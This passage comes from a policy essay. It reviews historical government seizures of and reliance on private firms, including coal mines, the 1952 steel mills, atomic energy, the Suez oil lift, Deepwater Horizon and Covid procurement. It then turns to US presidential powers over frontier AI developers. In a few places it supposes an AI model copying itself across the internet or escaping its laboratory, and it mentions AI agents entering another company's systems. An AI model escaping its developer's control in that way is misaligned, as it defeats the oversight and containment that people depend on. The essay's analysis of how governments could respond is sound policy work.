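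The union later argued in court that the government's role in running the mines was mostly fictional. The Supreme Court disagreed and treated the mines as if the government legally owned them, although miners probably noticed little difference in who gave them orders.

Truman's (1946) order, *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession*, required the government to return each mine within 60 days of its output recovering. The government kept the Tennessee mine for 13 months. A fire had closed it for about five of those months, so the delay may have been justified, but a time limit that starts only when production recovers can allow a very long seizure.

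Leaving managers in place also works only if they cooperate. In 1944 the mail-order company Montgomery Ward ignored an order from the National War Labor Board to recognise a union. Roosevelt had the company seized, and 30 soldiers with rifles marched into its Chicago headquarters, according to the ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952*. Soldiers eventually carried the chief executive out of the building. The government could remove an obstructive executive from a frontier developer just as easily, but it would still need engineers willing to carry out its orders.

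### Who bears the losses?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. For a temporary seizure, this is normally the cost of renting the property. But nobody would have wanted to rent a coal mine during a strike, and the Pewee Coal Company, which owned the Tennessee mine, had been losing money every year.

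Pewee lost $36,128.96 during the first seizure, from May to October 1943, and sued for all of it. The Court of Claims awarded only $2,241.26, mostly for wage increases that the government had ordered. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the award 5–4, but the majority disagreed on the reasons.

Four justices thought that the government had become the proprietor of the business, so it should take the profits and bear all the losses, even if Pewee would have lost more without the seizure. Justice Stanley Reed thought that the government owed only for losses it had caused, because otherwise it would have to rescue every failing railway or mine it needed in an emergency. The four dissenters would have awarded Pewee nothing.

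Reed's narrower view in effect decided later claims. In 1958, the United States Court of Claims ruled on the next three seizures. It found that Pewee had lost $71,740.30 in total but could recover only the $4,145.48 it had spent on government-ordered benefits. In both cases, the recoverable amount was about 6% of the loss.

The same rule could be far more expensive for AI. Pewee's losses were small and mostly not caused by the government, whereas a company forced to withdraw its most profitable model could claim a very large loss that the government had plainly caused. The government would argue that stopping a dangerous activity is regulation, not a taking of property, and it might win. Congress would still do better to settle in advance who will pay, so that an official deciding whether to shut down a model in an emergency does not also have to work that out.

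### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a few hours before steelworkers were due to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States. Under Truman's order, the existing managers would continue their work unless Sawyer directed otherwise, and the companies could keep paying dividends. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

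Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that it came from neither. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected allowing seizures in labour emergencies. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that did allow the president to take property. One was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. The government called the Act's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis, but even if it was, that did not give Truman the power to ignore it.

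Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion, which has become the standard way to think about presidential power. He described three situations:

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and whatever Congress can delegate to him.
- **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** The president must rely on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
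- **The action conflicts with what Congress wants.** The president's power is at its weakest. He has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with the problem. He also suspected that the framers had left a general emergency power out of the Constitution because they thought such powers would "tend to kindle emergencies".

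The ruling does not settle what a president could do in a sudden catastrophe. Justice Harold Burton voted against Truman but left open what a president could do about an imminent invasion or attack, which the country was not facing. Justice Tom Clark also voted against Truman, but believed the president has extensive independent authority in a grave emergency if Congress has not laid down a procedure for it. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. A model copying itself across the internet would be closer to the kind of catastrophe Burton described than the dispute over steelworkers' pay was.

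Under Clark's reasoning, if Congress creates a procedure, the president generally has to follow it, even if it is slow. A badly designed AI emergency law could therefore leave the president with less room to act than he would have without one.

The Court moved quickly, but the government still held the mills for most of the eight weeks before the decision. This delay was tolerable in 1952 because judges could give the mills back, but a court could not undo the release of a dangerous AI model or the deletion of one that a hospital needed.

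### Atomic energy after 1946

The government had paid for almost all of the atomic industry during the war, so it did not have to seize it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the industry under a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission had a legal monopoly and owned both the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that produced it. It also controlled access to information about making weapons.

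Even so, contractors did most of the work. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, as it had during the war. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state, and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The commission chose the goals, paid for the work and owned the results, while the contractors hired and managed the scientists. This probably made recruitment easier, since a physicist could work on a government programme while still employed by a university.

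The arrangement kept experts as operators and gave public officials the power to supervise them, but it did not remove conflicts of interest. The worst one was inside the government. When Congress allowed private companies to build and own nuclear reactors in 1954, it told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. General Electric, which already ran Hanford for the commission, became one of the main companies selling reactors that needed the commission's approval.

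In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's own safety advisers said they had too little information to be confident that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe. The commission let construction begin anyway. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt. The commissioners had an interest in the project even if they owned no shares in it, because their agency existed partly to make nuclear power succeed.

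Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency, which joined the Department of Energy in 1977, took over research and weapons. Separating the two jobs had taken 20 years. Contractors continued to run the laboratories throughout.

### Ownership, command and expertise

Legal ownership is a poor guide to who made the decisions. The government never owned the railways, but McAdoo changed how they worked far more than the interior secretary changed the mines, which were legally government facilities. McAdoo wanted rival companies to share tracks and stations, so he needed managers who answered only to him. The government wanted the same coal from the same mines, and the existing managers could supply it without much supervision.

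An AI emergency would probably be more like the railway case. The government might want a company to stop a training run, hand over computing capacity to a rival or let outsiders inspect a model, and it could not rely on the company's president to make those decisions against the company's interests. McAdoo's arrangement, in which managers resigned from their companies and took orders and pay from the government, is the best model for anyone with authority over several companies. The engineers who carry out the orders could stay in their jobs, as most railway workers did.

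But the comparison is weaker for staff. A railway needed a huge workforce, most of whom had no similar job to go to if they disliked the new management. Frontier developers have far fewer employees, and only a fraction of them know how to train the most capable models. Those people can join a competitor or move abroad. Any plan to nationalise the companies therefore risks securing the buildings and computers but losing the expertise the government wanted. McAdoo worried about losing expertise even in 1918, and argued that salaries had to stay high enough for younger men to see a future in railway work.

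Software, unlike a mine, is also easy to copy. This could make some seizures unnecessary, because the government can demand a copy of a model while the company keeps using its own. It also makes seizure less useful for containment, because taking over the company will not retrieve a copy that a thief or the model itself has already put on servers abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission could guard plutonium, which is difficult to make. The closest equivalent in AI is the large stock of specialised chips needed to train and run the models.

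Finally, officials in 1918 could count freight cars and see whether the backlog was shrinking. A frontier developer does research, so neither it nor the government knows exactly what the next model will be able to do. If officials leave the managers alone as long as output holds up, as the government did in coal, they could miss when a laboratory's work becomes dangerous.

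## What did later crises show about relying on the companies involved?

Since the steel case, American and British governments have mostly met emergencies by leaving companies in private hands and asking for their help. The companies usually had something the government lacked, such as tankers, deep-sea robots or people who knew how to make a vaccine. There are good records of how this went during Suez, the 2008 financial crisis, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Covid-19, because legislators, auditors or judges investigated afterwards.

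### Oil for Europe, 1956 to 1957

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt that autumn. In early November Egypt blocked the canal with sunken ships, and saboteurs in Syria cut the main oil pipeline to the Mediterranean. Most of Western Europe's oil had come through the canal or the pipeline.

The United States and Venezuela had oil to spare, but getting it to Europe meant rearranging much of the world's tanker fleet. Nobody in Washington had the international oil companies' daily experience of that kind of work. In August, while the Suez Canal was still open, the US government had organized 15 American companies into the Middle East Emergency Committee. The committee operated under the Voluntary Agreement Relating to Foreign Petroleum Supply, which gave its members some protection from antitrust law. A State Department index lists the agreement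 under the Defense Production Act. The companies would pool information about ships and stocks and propose which of them should send oil where, so that fewer tankers had to make the long trip around Africa.

This was awkward for the Justice Department, which had been suing five of the largest companies since 1953 for running an oil cartel. Attorney General Herbert Brownell had to approve a plan for them to cooperate. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss*, he approved it reluctantly because there were not enough tankers to meet Europe's needs. He added that he might well find parts of it "objectionable in other circumstances".

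The government decided whether and when to send the oil, and the companies worked out how. President Eisenhower, angry with Britain and France, held the plan back for most of November, until they agreed to withdraw. The State Department's document collection *Suez Crisis* covers the plan's activation and the Anglo-French decision to withdraw in the same chapter.

The oil lift, petrol rationing and a mild winter got Europe through until the canal reopened in April 1957. But in January an affiliate of Standard Oil of New Jersey had raised the price it paid for American crude by 35 cents a barrel, and other companies followed. Two Senate subcommittees then held nine days of hearings, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Emergency Oil Lift Program and Related Oil Problems* (1957). According to Time's *OIL*, companies had raised prices by as much as 12% and also faced reports that they were sending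 Europe too little. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, who chaired one of the subcommittees, concluded that small independent producers had needed the increase. The Committee was also not responsible for all of the shortfall, since a Texas state agency was slow to raise its limits on how much oil wells could pump.

In 1958 a grand jury indicted 29 oil companies for fixing prices, but a judge acquitted all of them in 1960, so nobody proved that they had colluded. Still, the government had let competitors meet to discuss supply without controlling what they charged, and it could not show whether the meetings had made it easier for them to raise prices. Frontier developers that coordinated an emergency pause would raise a similar problem, because they would learn much about each other's computing capacity and release plans.

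### The Federal Reserve's advisers and directors, 2008

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central banking system, ran much of the emergency lending in the financial crisis. In March 2008, it helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns by financing about $30 billion of mostly mortgage-related assets that the buyer, JPMorgan, did not want. The New York Fed had nobody who could value and manage such a portfolio, so it hired BlackRock, a large asset manager, without inviting other firms to compete.

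BlackRock also traded similar securities for its own clients, who would have benefited from knowing what the New York Fed planned to sell. The New York Fed relied mainly on contract terms to manage this conflict, such as requiring BlackRock to keep the staff who worked on the Fed's portfolio apart from its fund managers. In March, the New York Fed had only a weekend to save Bear Stearns, so it could hardly have run a competition for the work. It had less justification late that year, when it again gave BlackRock work without competition, this time on assets connected to the insurer AIG.

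In July 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the New York Fed had awarded most of its contracts for work on the emergency lending without competition, including eight of the ten largest, and had lacked a comprehensive policy on contractors' conflicts of interest. The portfolios BlackRock managed did well enough to repay the New York Fed's loans in full, with interest, by 2012. This is good evidence of competence, but little evidence of whether the fees were fair or whether BlackRock's clients gained anything.

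The conflict of interest that embarrassed the Fed most involved Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York Fed's board while he was a director and shareholder of Goldman Sachs. Each regional Fed bank has nine directors, and the three in Class C are supposed to represent the public, so they may not hold shares in a bank. Friedman was a Class C director, but the rules allowed his ties to Goldman while it was an investment bank.

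In September 2008 Goldman became a bank holding company, with the New York Fed's approval, and gained access to its cheap credit. The change made Friedman ineligible to keep serving. The New York Fed asked for a waiver instead of removing him, according to American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed*. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington granted it without knowing that he had bought more Goldman shares, according to *GAO Raises Serious Concerns about Conflicts of Interest and Inadequate Transparency*, from the watchdog group POGO. *GAO Finds Serious Conflicts at the Fed*, from Senator Sanders's office, places the purchases between November 2008 and January 2009 and notes that the Fed did not make the waiver public. When the press found out, Friedman defended his holding but resigned to spare the Fed the controversy (Fox Business' *Geithner gave Fed official waiver on AIG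 holdings*).

Friedman may not have influenced any decision about Goldman. In a second report in October 2011, GAO found that directors played only a limited role in supervising banks, such as voting on some budgets and appointments. But appointments can matter. In the winter of 2008–09, Friedman led the search for the New York Fed's next president, and the board chose William Dudley, who had been Goldman's chief economist before joining the New York Fed.

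The same report identified 18 current and former directors from nine of the 12 regional banks who had ties to institutions that had used the emergency programmes. One was Jeffrey Immelt, the chief executive of General Electric. The New York Fed had consulted his company while designing a programme to buy short-term corporate debt, and General Electric later raised $16 billion through it. Sanders, a longstanding critic of the Fed, presented this as a conflict of interest. Consulting the company was also sensible, since it was one of the biggest issuers of that debt and knew how the market had seized up. But the New York Fed could have asked for its advice without having its chief executive on the board.

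Waivers like Friedman's were rare, but most of the regional banks had no formal process for requesting them. GAO recommended that the banks adopt a process and consider publishing the waivers, and it now lists the recommendation as implemented. Publication would have helped Friedman too, because in 2009 he had to defend a secret exemption for a bank the public already distrusted, and by then it was hard to show that the exemption had done no harm.

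### BP and the size of the leak, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil began to escape from a BP well about a mile under the Gulf of Mexico. The government had no equipment for working at that depth. US law requires the company responsible for a spill to pay for the response and carry it out under federal direction, so BP's staff worked with the Coast Guard and other agencies in what was called the Unified Command. When people demanded that the government remove BP from the response, Admiral Thad Allen, who led the federal effort, asked what he was supposed to replace it with.

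BP wanted to stop the leak as badly as anyone, but it had much less reason to want an accurate measurement, because federal fines depended on the number of barrels spilled. The official estimates rose over time.

| Date of announcement | Official estimate (barrels a day) |
| --- | --- |
| 24 April | 1,000 |
| 28 April | 5,000 |
| 27 May | 12,000–19,000 |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 |
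| 2 August (final) | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

The first figure seems to have come from BP. The second came from a government scientist and remained the official estimate for four weeks. On 12 May BP released a 30-second video of the leak. Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, measured how fast features in the plume moved between frames. Within a day he had calculated a flow of about 70,000 barrels a day, which was much closer to the final estimate than the Unified Command's figures were.

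A week later, the government set up a Flow Rate Technical Group of federal and university scientists. The company still controlled much of the evidence, and *Deepwater Horizon Release Estimate of Rate by PIV* was based on video from a hard drive that BP had provided. But the group used several methods, so it did not depend on any one. One team studied a tube that BP had inserted into the broken pipe to collect oil, and concluded that at least 11,000 barrels a day were escaping, according to the Interior Department's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing*. Scientists at Berkeley Lab, a federal laboratory, modelled the flow and estimated 60,000 to 100,000 barrels a day, two months before the final estimate (R&D World's *Looking back on the race to estimate oil flow from Deepwater Horizon*).

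The final estimate drew on pressure readings that the scientists took while closing the valves on a new cap. It implied that the well had released 4.9 million barrels of oil. The Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* gives the total as more than 200 million gallons over about 84 days. A team led by NOAA, the federal ocean and atmosphere agency, later got a very similar result from chemical measurements, using none of the data behind the original estimates.

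The government shared the blame with BP for the low figures. In late April or early May, NOAA scientists asked to publish their worst-case estimates, and the White House budget office refused, according to PBS's *Government Underestimated, Underreported Oil Spill Size* (2010). PBS was reporting the work of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama had appointed. The commission's staff wrote in a draft paper, *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, that the low estimates made the government look either incompetent or less than candid.

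The low flow estimate probably also led to wasted effort. In late May BP tried and failed to force the oil back down by pumping heavy mud into the well. According to the Justice Department, BP's engineers had privately concluded that this would probably fail if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing, while the company's public estimate was still 5,000. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its flow estimates, but a jury acquitted the executive prosecutors blamed.

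Government scientists gained authority over BP gradually. In May Obama sent his energy secretary, the physicist Steven Chu, to BP's offices in Houston with experts from the national laboratories. At first they mostly asked questions and offered advice. After pumping mud into the well failed to stop the leak, the government began requiring BP to hand over data and get approval before each major step. On 11 June, the day after the estimate of the leak's size doubled, the Coast Guard gave BP 48 hours to find more capacity for collecting oil.

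In July BP fitted a tight cap and was ready to shut it. Chu's team made the company wait a day, because closing the cap might have forced oil out through the sides of the well and up through the seabed, where nobody could have stopped it. When BP did shut the cap, on 15 July, the pressure rose less than hoped, which could have meant a hidden leak or just that the reservoir had lost a lot of oil. Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey modelled the reservoir overnight and showed that the reading was consistent with a sound well, so the government let BP keep the cap closed. BP's engineers had favoured that too, but the government no longer had to rely on their judgment alone.

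BP and the government continued to argue in court about how much oil had spilled. BP claimed that 2.45 million barrels had reached the Gulf, the government claimed 4.19 million, and in 2015 a judge put the figure at 3.19 million. In an AI emergency, the disputed number might be how many copies of a model are running outside the company, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs. OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine, much as BP controlled the video.

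### The vaccine chiefs, 2020

In May 2020 the US and British governments each recruited someone from the drug industry to lead their search for a Covid-19 vaccine, but they handled conflicts of interest quite differently.

The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, made Moncef Slaoui its chief adviser. He had run the vaccines business at the drug company GSK and sat on the board of Moderna, which was developing one of the leading candidates. Slaoui worked for a dollar, like the executives of 1942, but he was a contractor rather than a government employee. He was therefore not covered by federal ethics rules that would have required him to disclose his finances and either sell shares or stand aside from some decisions.

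Moncef Slaoui, the chief adviser to Operation Warp Speed, left Moderna's board and gave up stock options worth about $12 million. He kept about $10 million of GSK shares, which he described as his retirement savings, and promised to donate any increase in their value to medical research. At the end of July 2020, the government agreed to pay GSK and its partner Sanofi up to $2.1 billion for a vaccine.

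There is no good evidence that Slaoui's shares influenced which vaccines Warp Speed backed. It chose six main candidates, and almost anyone choosing six at the time would have considered both Moderna and the Sanofi–GSK partnership. The Moderna vaccine worked and regulators authorised it in December, while the Sanofi–GSK one fell behind and never came into use in the United States. But Slaoui's contract let him avoid the public disclosure that others would have needed to check for influence. The government could have hired him as an employee and granted a public, limited exemption for his GSK shares.

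Britain's Vaccine Taskforce began as a small group of civil servants in the business department. They knew little about recent vaccine technology and had few contacts in the industry, according to *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025), written for the public inquiry into the pandemic. Prime Minister Boris Johnson appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who built biotech companies, to lead a new version of the taskforce for six months without pay.

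The appointment was informal. There was no open competition, Bingham had been at university with Johnson, and her husband was a Treasury minister. The checks on her financial interests were much stricter. Officials examined all her companies and funds before she started. She left two boards and committees, and her firm agreed that none of its funds would invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she was in the post. One of these funds, a public trust that investors judged against a biotech index, had to stop trading vaccine shares during 2020 and for 12 months after she left. Vaccine shares then soared, so the restriction cost the trust's investors money.

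Bingham also had less formal power than her title suggested. She told a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that her steering group could only recommend deals and had no authority to spend. Civil servants negotiated the contracts, a committee of ministers made the large spending decisions, and the business secretary answered to Parliament. This arrangement was fast because it had a dedicated budget and she had a direct line to the prime minister. She had demanded both before accepting the job. She thought that without Johnson's authority, rivalry between the business and health departments would have slowed everything down.

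Her outside position also helped when Johnson told her he hoped the first successful vaccine would have a British flag on it. Bingham replied that her job was to find one that worked, wherever it came from. In December 2020 Britain began giving people a vaccine from the American company Pfizer and its German partner, BioNTech.

The arrangement had potential conflicts of interest. Bingham chose Clive Dix as her deputy after backing him as chief executive of two companies, and the head of the biotech industry's trade association sat on her steering group. By her own account, everyone went through the same conflict review and no one was involved with a Covid-19 vaccine company. The inquiry's lead counsel also called the process "quite a robust" one. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, praised the taskforce's excellent work in her April 2026 *Module 4 Chair's Statement* and wanted future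 governments to set up similar bodies quickly. She also credited decades of earlier research and a flexible regulator, neither of which Bingham's team had created.

The taskforce was less successful at building lasting capacity. Johnson had asked it to make Britain more resilient to future pandemics, but Bingham told the inquiry that it had succeeded only "very modestly" because no one in government followed up its plans. Much of the expertise was lost when the people who had worked on it left, as had happened with the War Industries Board in 1918. Hallett has recommended a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations.

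### Britain's priority lane for protective equipment

While Bingham was choosing vaccines, other officials were trying to buy masks, gowns and gloves when every country wanted them. More than 15,000 potential suppliers got in touch. In April 2020 the buying team created a high-priority lane for offers that came through ministers' offices, members of Parliament, officials and senior health staff, reasoning that these offers were more credible or urgent.

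The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that 47 of the 493 suppliers in the priority lane had won contracts, against 104 of 14,892 in the ordinary lane. Suppliers in the priority lane were therefore almost 14 times as likely to succeed. Officials later found more winners in the priority lane, and a health minister told Parliament in October 2025 that the total was 52 (Smyth, 2025).

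The gap in success rates does not prove favouritism, because if officials had put the best offers in the priority lane, those offers would have succeeded more often anyway. But officials did not always record who had referred a supplier, and they put at least one company in the lane by mistake. The auditors also examined cases where ministers had potential conflicts of interest. They found that the ministers had declared these conflicts, and found no evidence that ministers took part in the buying decisions.

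The lane's suppliers won 115 contracts worth £3.8 billion. The government awarded 46 of these before May 2020, when it introduced a standard eight-stage check on suppliers, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of PPE contracts* (2022). More than half of the lane's suppliers delivered at least some equipment that was unsuitable for front-line use.

Connections were a poor way to find reliable suppliers, but the ordinary route was not obviously much better. The health department thought it might not get value for £1.4 billion of the priority contracts, or 37% of their total value. Subtracting the priority contracts from the auditors' totals for both new buying routes leaves about £1.3 billion at risk out of £4.1 billion for the ordinary route, or 32%.

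Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, challenged nine contracts with three suppliers. The largest, with Ayanda, was for £252.5 million of masks, according to O'Farrell's (2022) judgment in *Good Law Project Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health*. The government argued that its duty to treat suppliers equally did not apply in the normal way to contracts awarded directly in an emergency. The High Court disagreed in January 2022. Halliday and Sammour (2022), two of the campaigners' barristers, explain that the judge held the priority lane unlawful because a referral from a senior person did not justify putting one offer ahead of a similar one.

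The campaigners lost on their other arguments. The judge found the decisions rational and refused a formal declaration because the government would very likely have awarded the same contracts if it had followed the law. Two of the companies' offers had deserved priority on their merits, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The ruling established an important principle, but it came 20 months after the government signed the contracts and did not change them.

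Hallett's inquiry reached a similar view in July 2026. It did not identify corruption or cronyism by ministers or officials in final contracting decisions, but it concluded that the lane embedded unfairness and that no government should repeat it (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE*, 2026). This verdict is incomplete because the inquiry has withheld its findings on one supplier, PPE Medpro, during a criminal investigation.

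The inquiry also found that almost £10 billion of the roughly £15 billion spent on protective equipment was wasted. Priority contracts came to only £3.8 billion, so most of the waste must have happened elsewhere. Hallett still thought the government was right to risk public money rather than lose supplies to other countries. She wrote in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* statement that officials had set up the priority lane under intense pressure from ministers to deal with offers of help. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) blames a lack of readiness more than bad intentions, including poor planning for how to use businesses and outside advisers. Officials had no list of reliable manufacturers, so they relied on a minister's contacts instead.

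### When company help was useful

BP is the most instructive of these companies because, in the same few weeks, it was a good source on how to close the well and a bad one on how much oil had spilled. It knew how to work on a deep-sea well and wanted to close this one, but it stood to pay more for every barrel counted. The oil companies of 1956 were similarly useful for scheduling tankers, but a government would have been unwise to let them advise on prices. So for each decision, it probably makes more sense to ask what the company would lose by answering honestly than to ask whether it can be trusted in general. A frontier developer would badly want to recapture an escaped model, but might be slower to work out how much damage it had done or whether its other models had the same fault.

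Independent tests also limited the harm that a biased recommendation could do. Slaoui and Bingham could recommend a vaccine, but clinical trials and regulators determined whether it worked. The US government had no comparable check on the flow of oil until it brought in its own scientists, and the UK government signed many of the early priority-lane contracts before its checks on suppliers were ready. Even the best test for dangerous behaviour in an AI model is much less reliable than a large vaccine trial, so an adviser with a conflict of interest could do more damage in AI than in medicine.

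Disclosure was a small burden by comparison. Bingham's conflict checks took place in the few days around her appointment and do not seem to have delayed the taskforce. Friedman's secret waiver and Slaoui's contract spared each of them some inconvenience but required the public to take a good deal on trust.

However, four crises are weak evidence for general rules. All four are famous and were investigated unusually thoroughly, and investigators tend to go where something has gone wrong. Companies have presumably helped in many smaller emergencies that nobody wrote a report about. All four cases come from the United States and Britain, and in none of them did the government try to manage without the industry, so they cannot show how much better or worse it would have done alone. People also judge these cases partly by how they turned out. Bingham told Johnson at the start that the chances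 of success were small. If every vaccine had failed, critics would probably now cite the same taskforce, with the same conflict checks, as a warning against putting a venture capitalist in charge.

The governments also had more time than they might get with AI. Washington formed its oil committee about three months before the canal closed, and Chu's team reached Houston about three weeks after the explosion, while the well was still flowing. OpenAI's agents entered and left Hugging Face's systems within three days.

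## What can a US president order AI companies to do?

Congress has never passed a law for AI emergencies, so a president would have to rely on powers it created for wars, sanctions, exports and radio stations. Some are very broad, but most let the president make a company deliver something or stop it dealing with foreigners. The most urgent order in an AI emergency might instead be to stop training a model inside the United States. Each power can be assessed by whether the president could use it to make a company supply a model to the government, change it, halt its training, shut it down or accept a government supervisor.

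### Declaring a national emergency

Declaring a national emergency does not by itself give the president power over AI companies. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which does not define an emergency, the president signs a declaration and names the laws he intends to use. Any penalties come from those laws.

The limits on emergency declarations are weak. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than 45 years. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did twice in 2019 over his border wall. A president could therefore easily declare an AI emergency, but would find it much harder to identify a law to use with it, because very few of the more than 100 powers Congress has attached to these declarations could plausibly apply to a frontier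 developer.

### Sanctions and foreign threats

Presidents most often declare emergencies to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions. The emergency must involve an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then investigate, block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Anyone who wilfully breaks such an order can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

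If a foreign state stole a model's weights, the president could use IEEPA to freeze the thieves' assets and forbid American cloud companies to rent them servers. The Act would be poorly suited to a model that escaped from a laboratory in California. The government might point out that the developer has foreign investors and customers, but it would still have to show that the threat itself came from abroad. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers a model's answers.

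In February 2026 the Supreme Court made it harder for presidents to interpret IEEPA broadly. Trump had used the act's power to "regulate … importation" to impose tariffs, and the Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts also suggested that courts should be sceptical when a president cites an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress, according to SCOTUSblog (2026).

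The ruling does not affect ordinary sanctions, because the Act expressly lets the president block and prohibit transactions. But it makes it harder to argue that a vague verb like "regulate" gives the president a general power over AI. Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording before they accept that Congress has delegated a power of vast importance. The majority split over the doctrine, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains, so a lower court would not have to apply it to an AI order.

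### Export controls

The president can use export controls without declaring an emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or shares certain technology with a foreign national inside the United States. Violations carry the same maximum criminal penalties as violations of IEEPA.

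Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. It has done this fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The 2018 Act exempts these decisions from most of the court review that usually applies to government agencies. A company that challenges one in court generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

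An export control order that bars all foreign nationals from using a model can cut off everyone's access to it, as happened in June 2026. But export controls do not let the government demand a model for itself, rewrite one or stop a training run.

### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing the president has to a power to shut AI down. In a proclaimed national emergency, he can close radio stations or hand control of them to a government department. He can do the same to facilities for "wire communication", but only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. The government has to compensate the owners. A company that disobeys faces a fine of just $5,000, although individuals can go to prison for a year, or for up to 20 years if they intended to harm the United States.

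Franklin Roosevelt used this law to control radio after Pearl Harbor, but no president has used it to shut down part of the internet. The cables that connect a data centre to the outside world are plausibly wire communication facilities. The chips that train a model are a harder case, because they mostly calculate rather than transmit messages. The president might therefore be able to disconnect a data centre but not stop the computers inside it. Disconnecting it could still help contain a model, but it would also cut off the data centre's other customers and any engineer trying to fix the problem remotely.

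Section 706 also comes closest to allowing a government supervisor, since it lets a department take control of a facility. To use it in response to a runaway model, the president would have to claim that the model amounted to a threat of war. Courts often defer to presidents on such claims, but nobody knows whether they would in this case.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law on directing private industry, gives the president his strongest power to make a company supply something. He does not have to declare an emergency to use it, because Title I lets him act when he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

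Title I contains two main powers. The first is the priority order, in which a government department puts a rating on a contract and the company must fill that contract before its other orders. The government does this routinely, including for software and IT services. The second power is allocation, which lets the president decide how materials, services and facilities are distributed. The government used it to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has used it very little since. To control the general civilian market for a material, the president must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

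If a company already sells an AI model, a priority order could require it to serve the government before other customers. An allocation order could perhaps reassign a cloud company's chips to defence work, which would deprive a training run that depended on them of computing power. No president has tried this, and a court might object if the real purpose were to stop the training. Wilfully disobeying an order under Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would probably take the prison term seriously.

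Title VII of the Act lets the government demand records and inspect premises. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report on their training runs and safety tests, although President Trump later revoked the order. This power to collect information may be the most useful one in the Act for an official trying to detect a problem. Title VII also allows the government to keep a volunteer reserve of industry executives it can call into service, a modern version of the dollar-a-year men. The reserve would give the government more people, but no new authority over the companies they came from.

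The DPA no longer lets the government take over a business, because its seizure procedure, which Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome for the steel mills, expired in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. But it covers articles and materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for military use, so it is a poor fit for an AI service with millions of civilian users.

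### Is the DPA in force?

As of 5 December 2026, the DPA is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it. The Act has always had an expiry date, which Congress most recently moved from 30 September as part of a stopgap funding bill (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill passed both chambers by very large margins and became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

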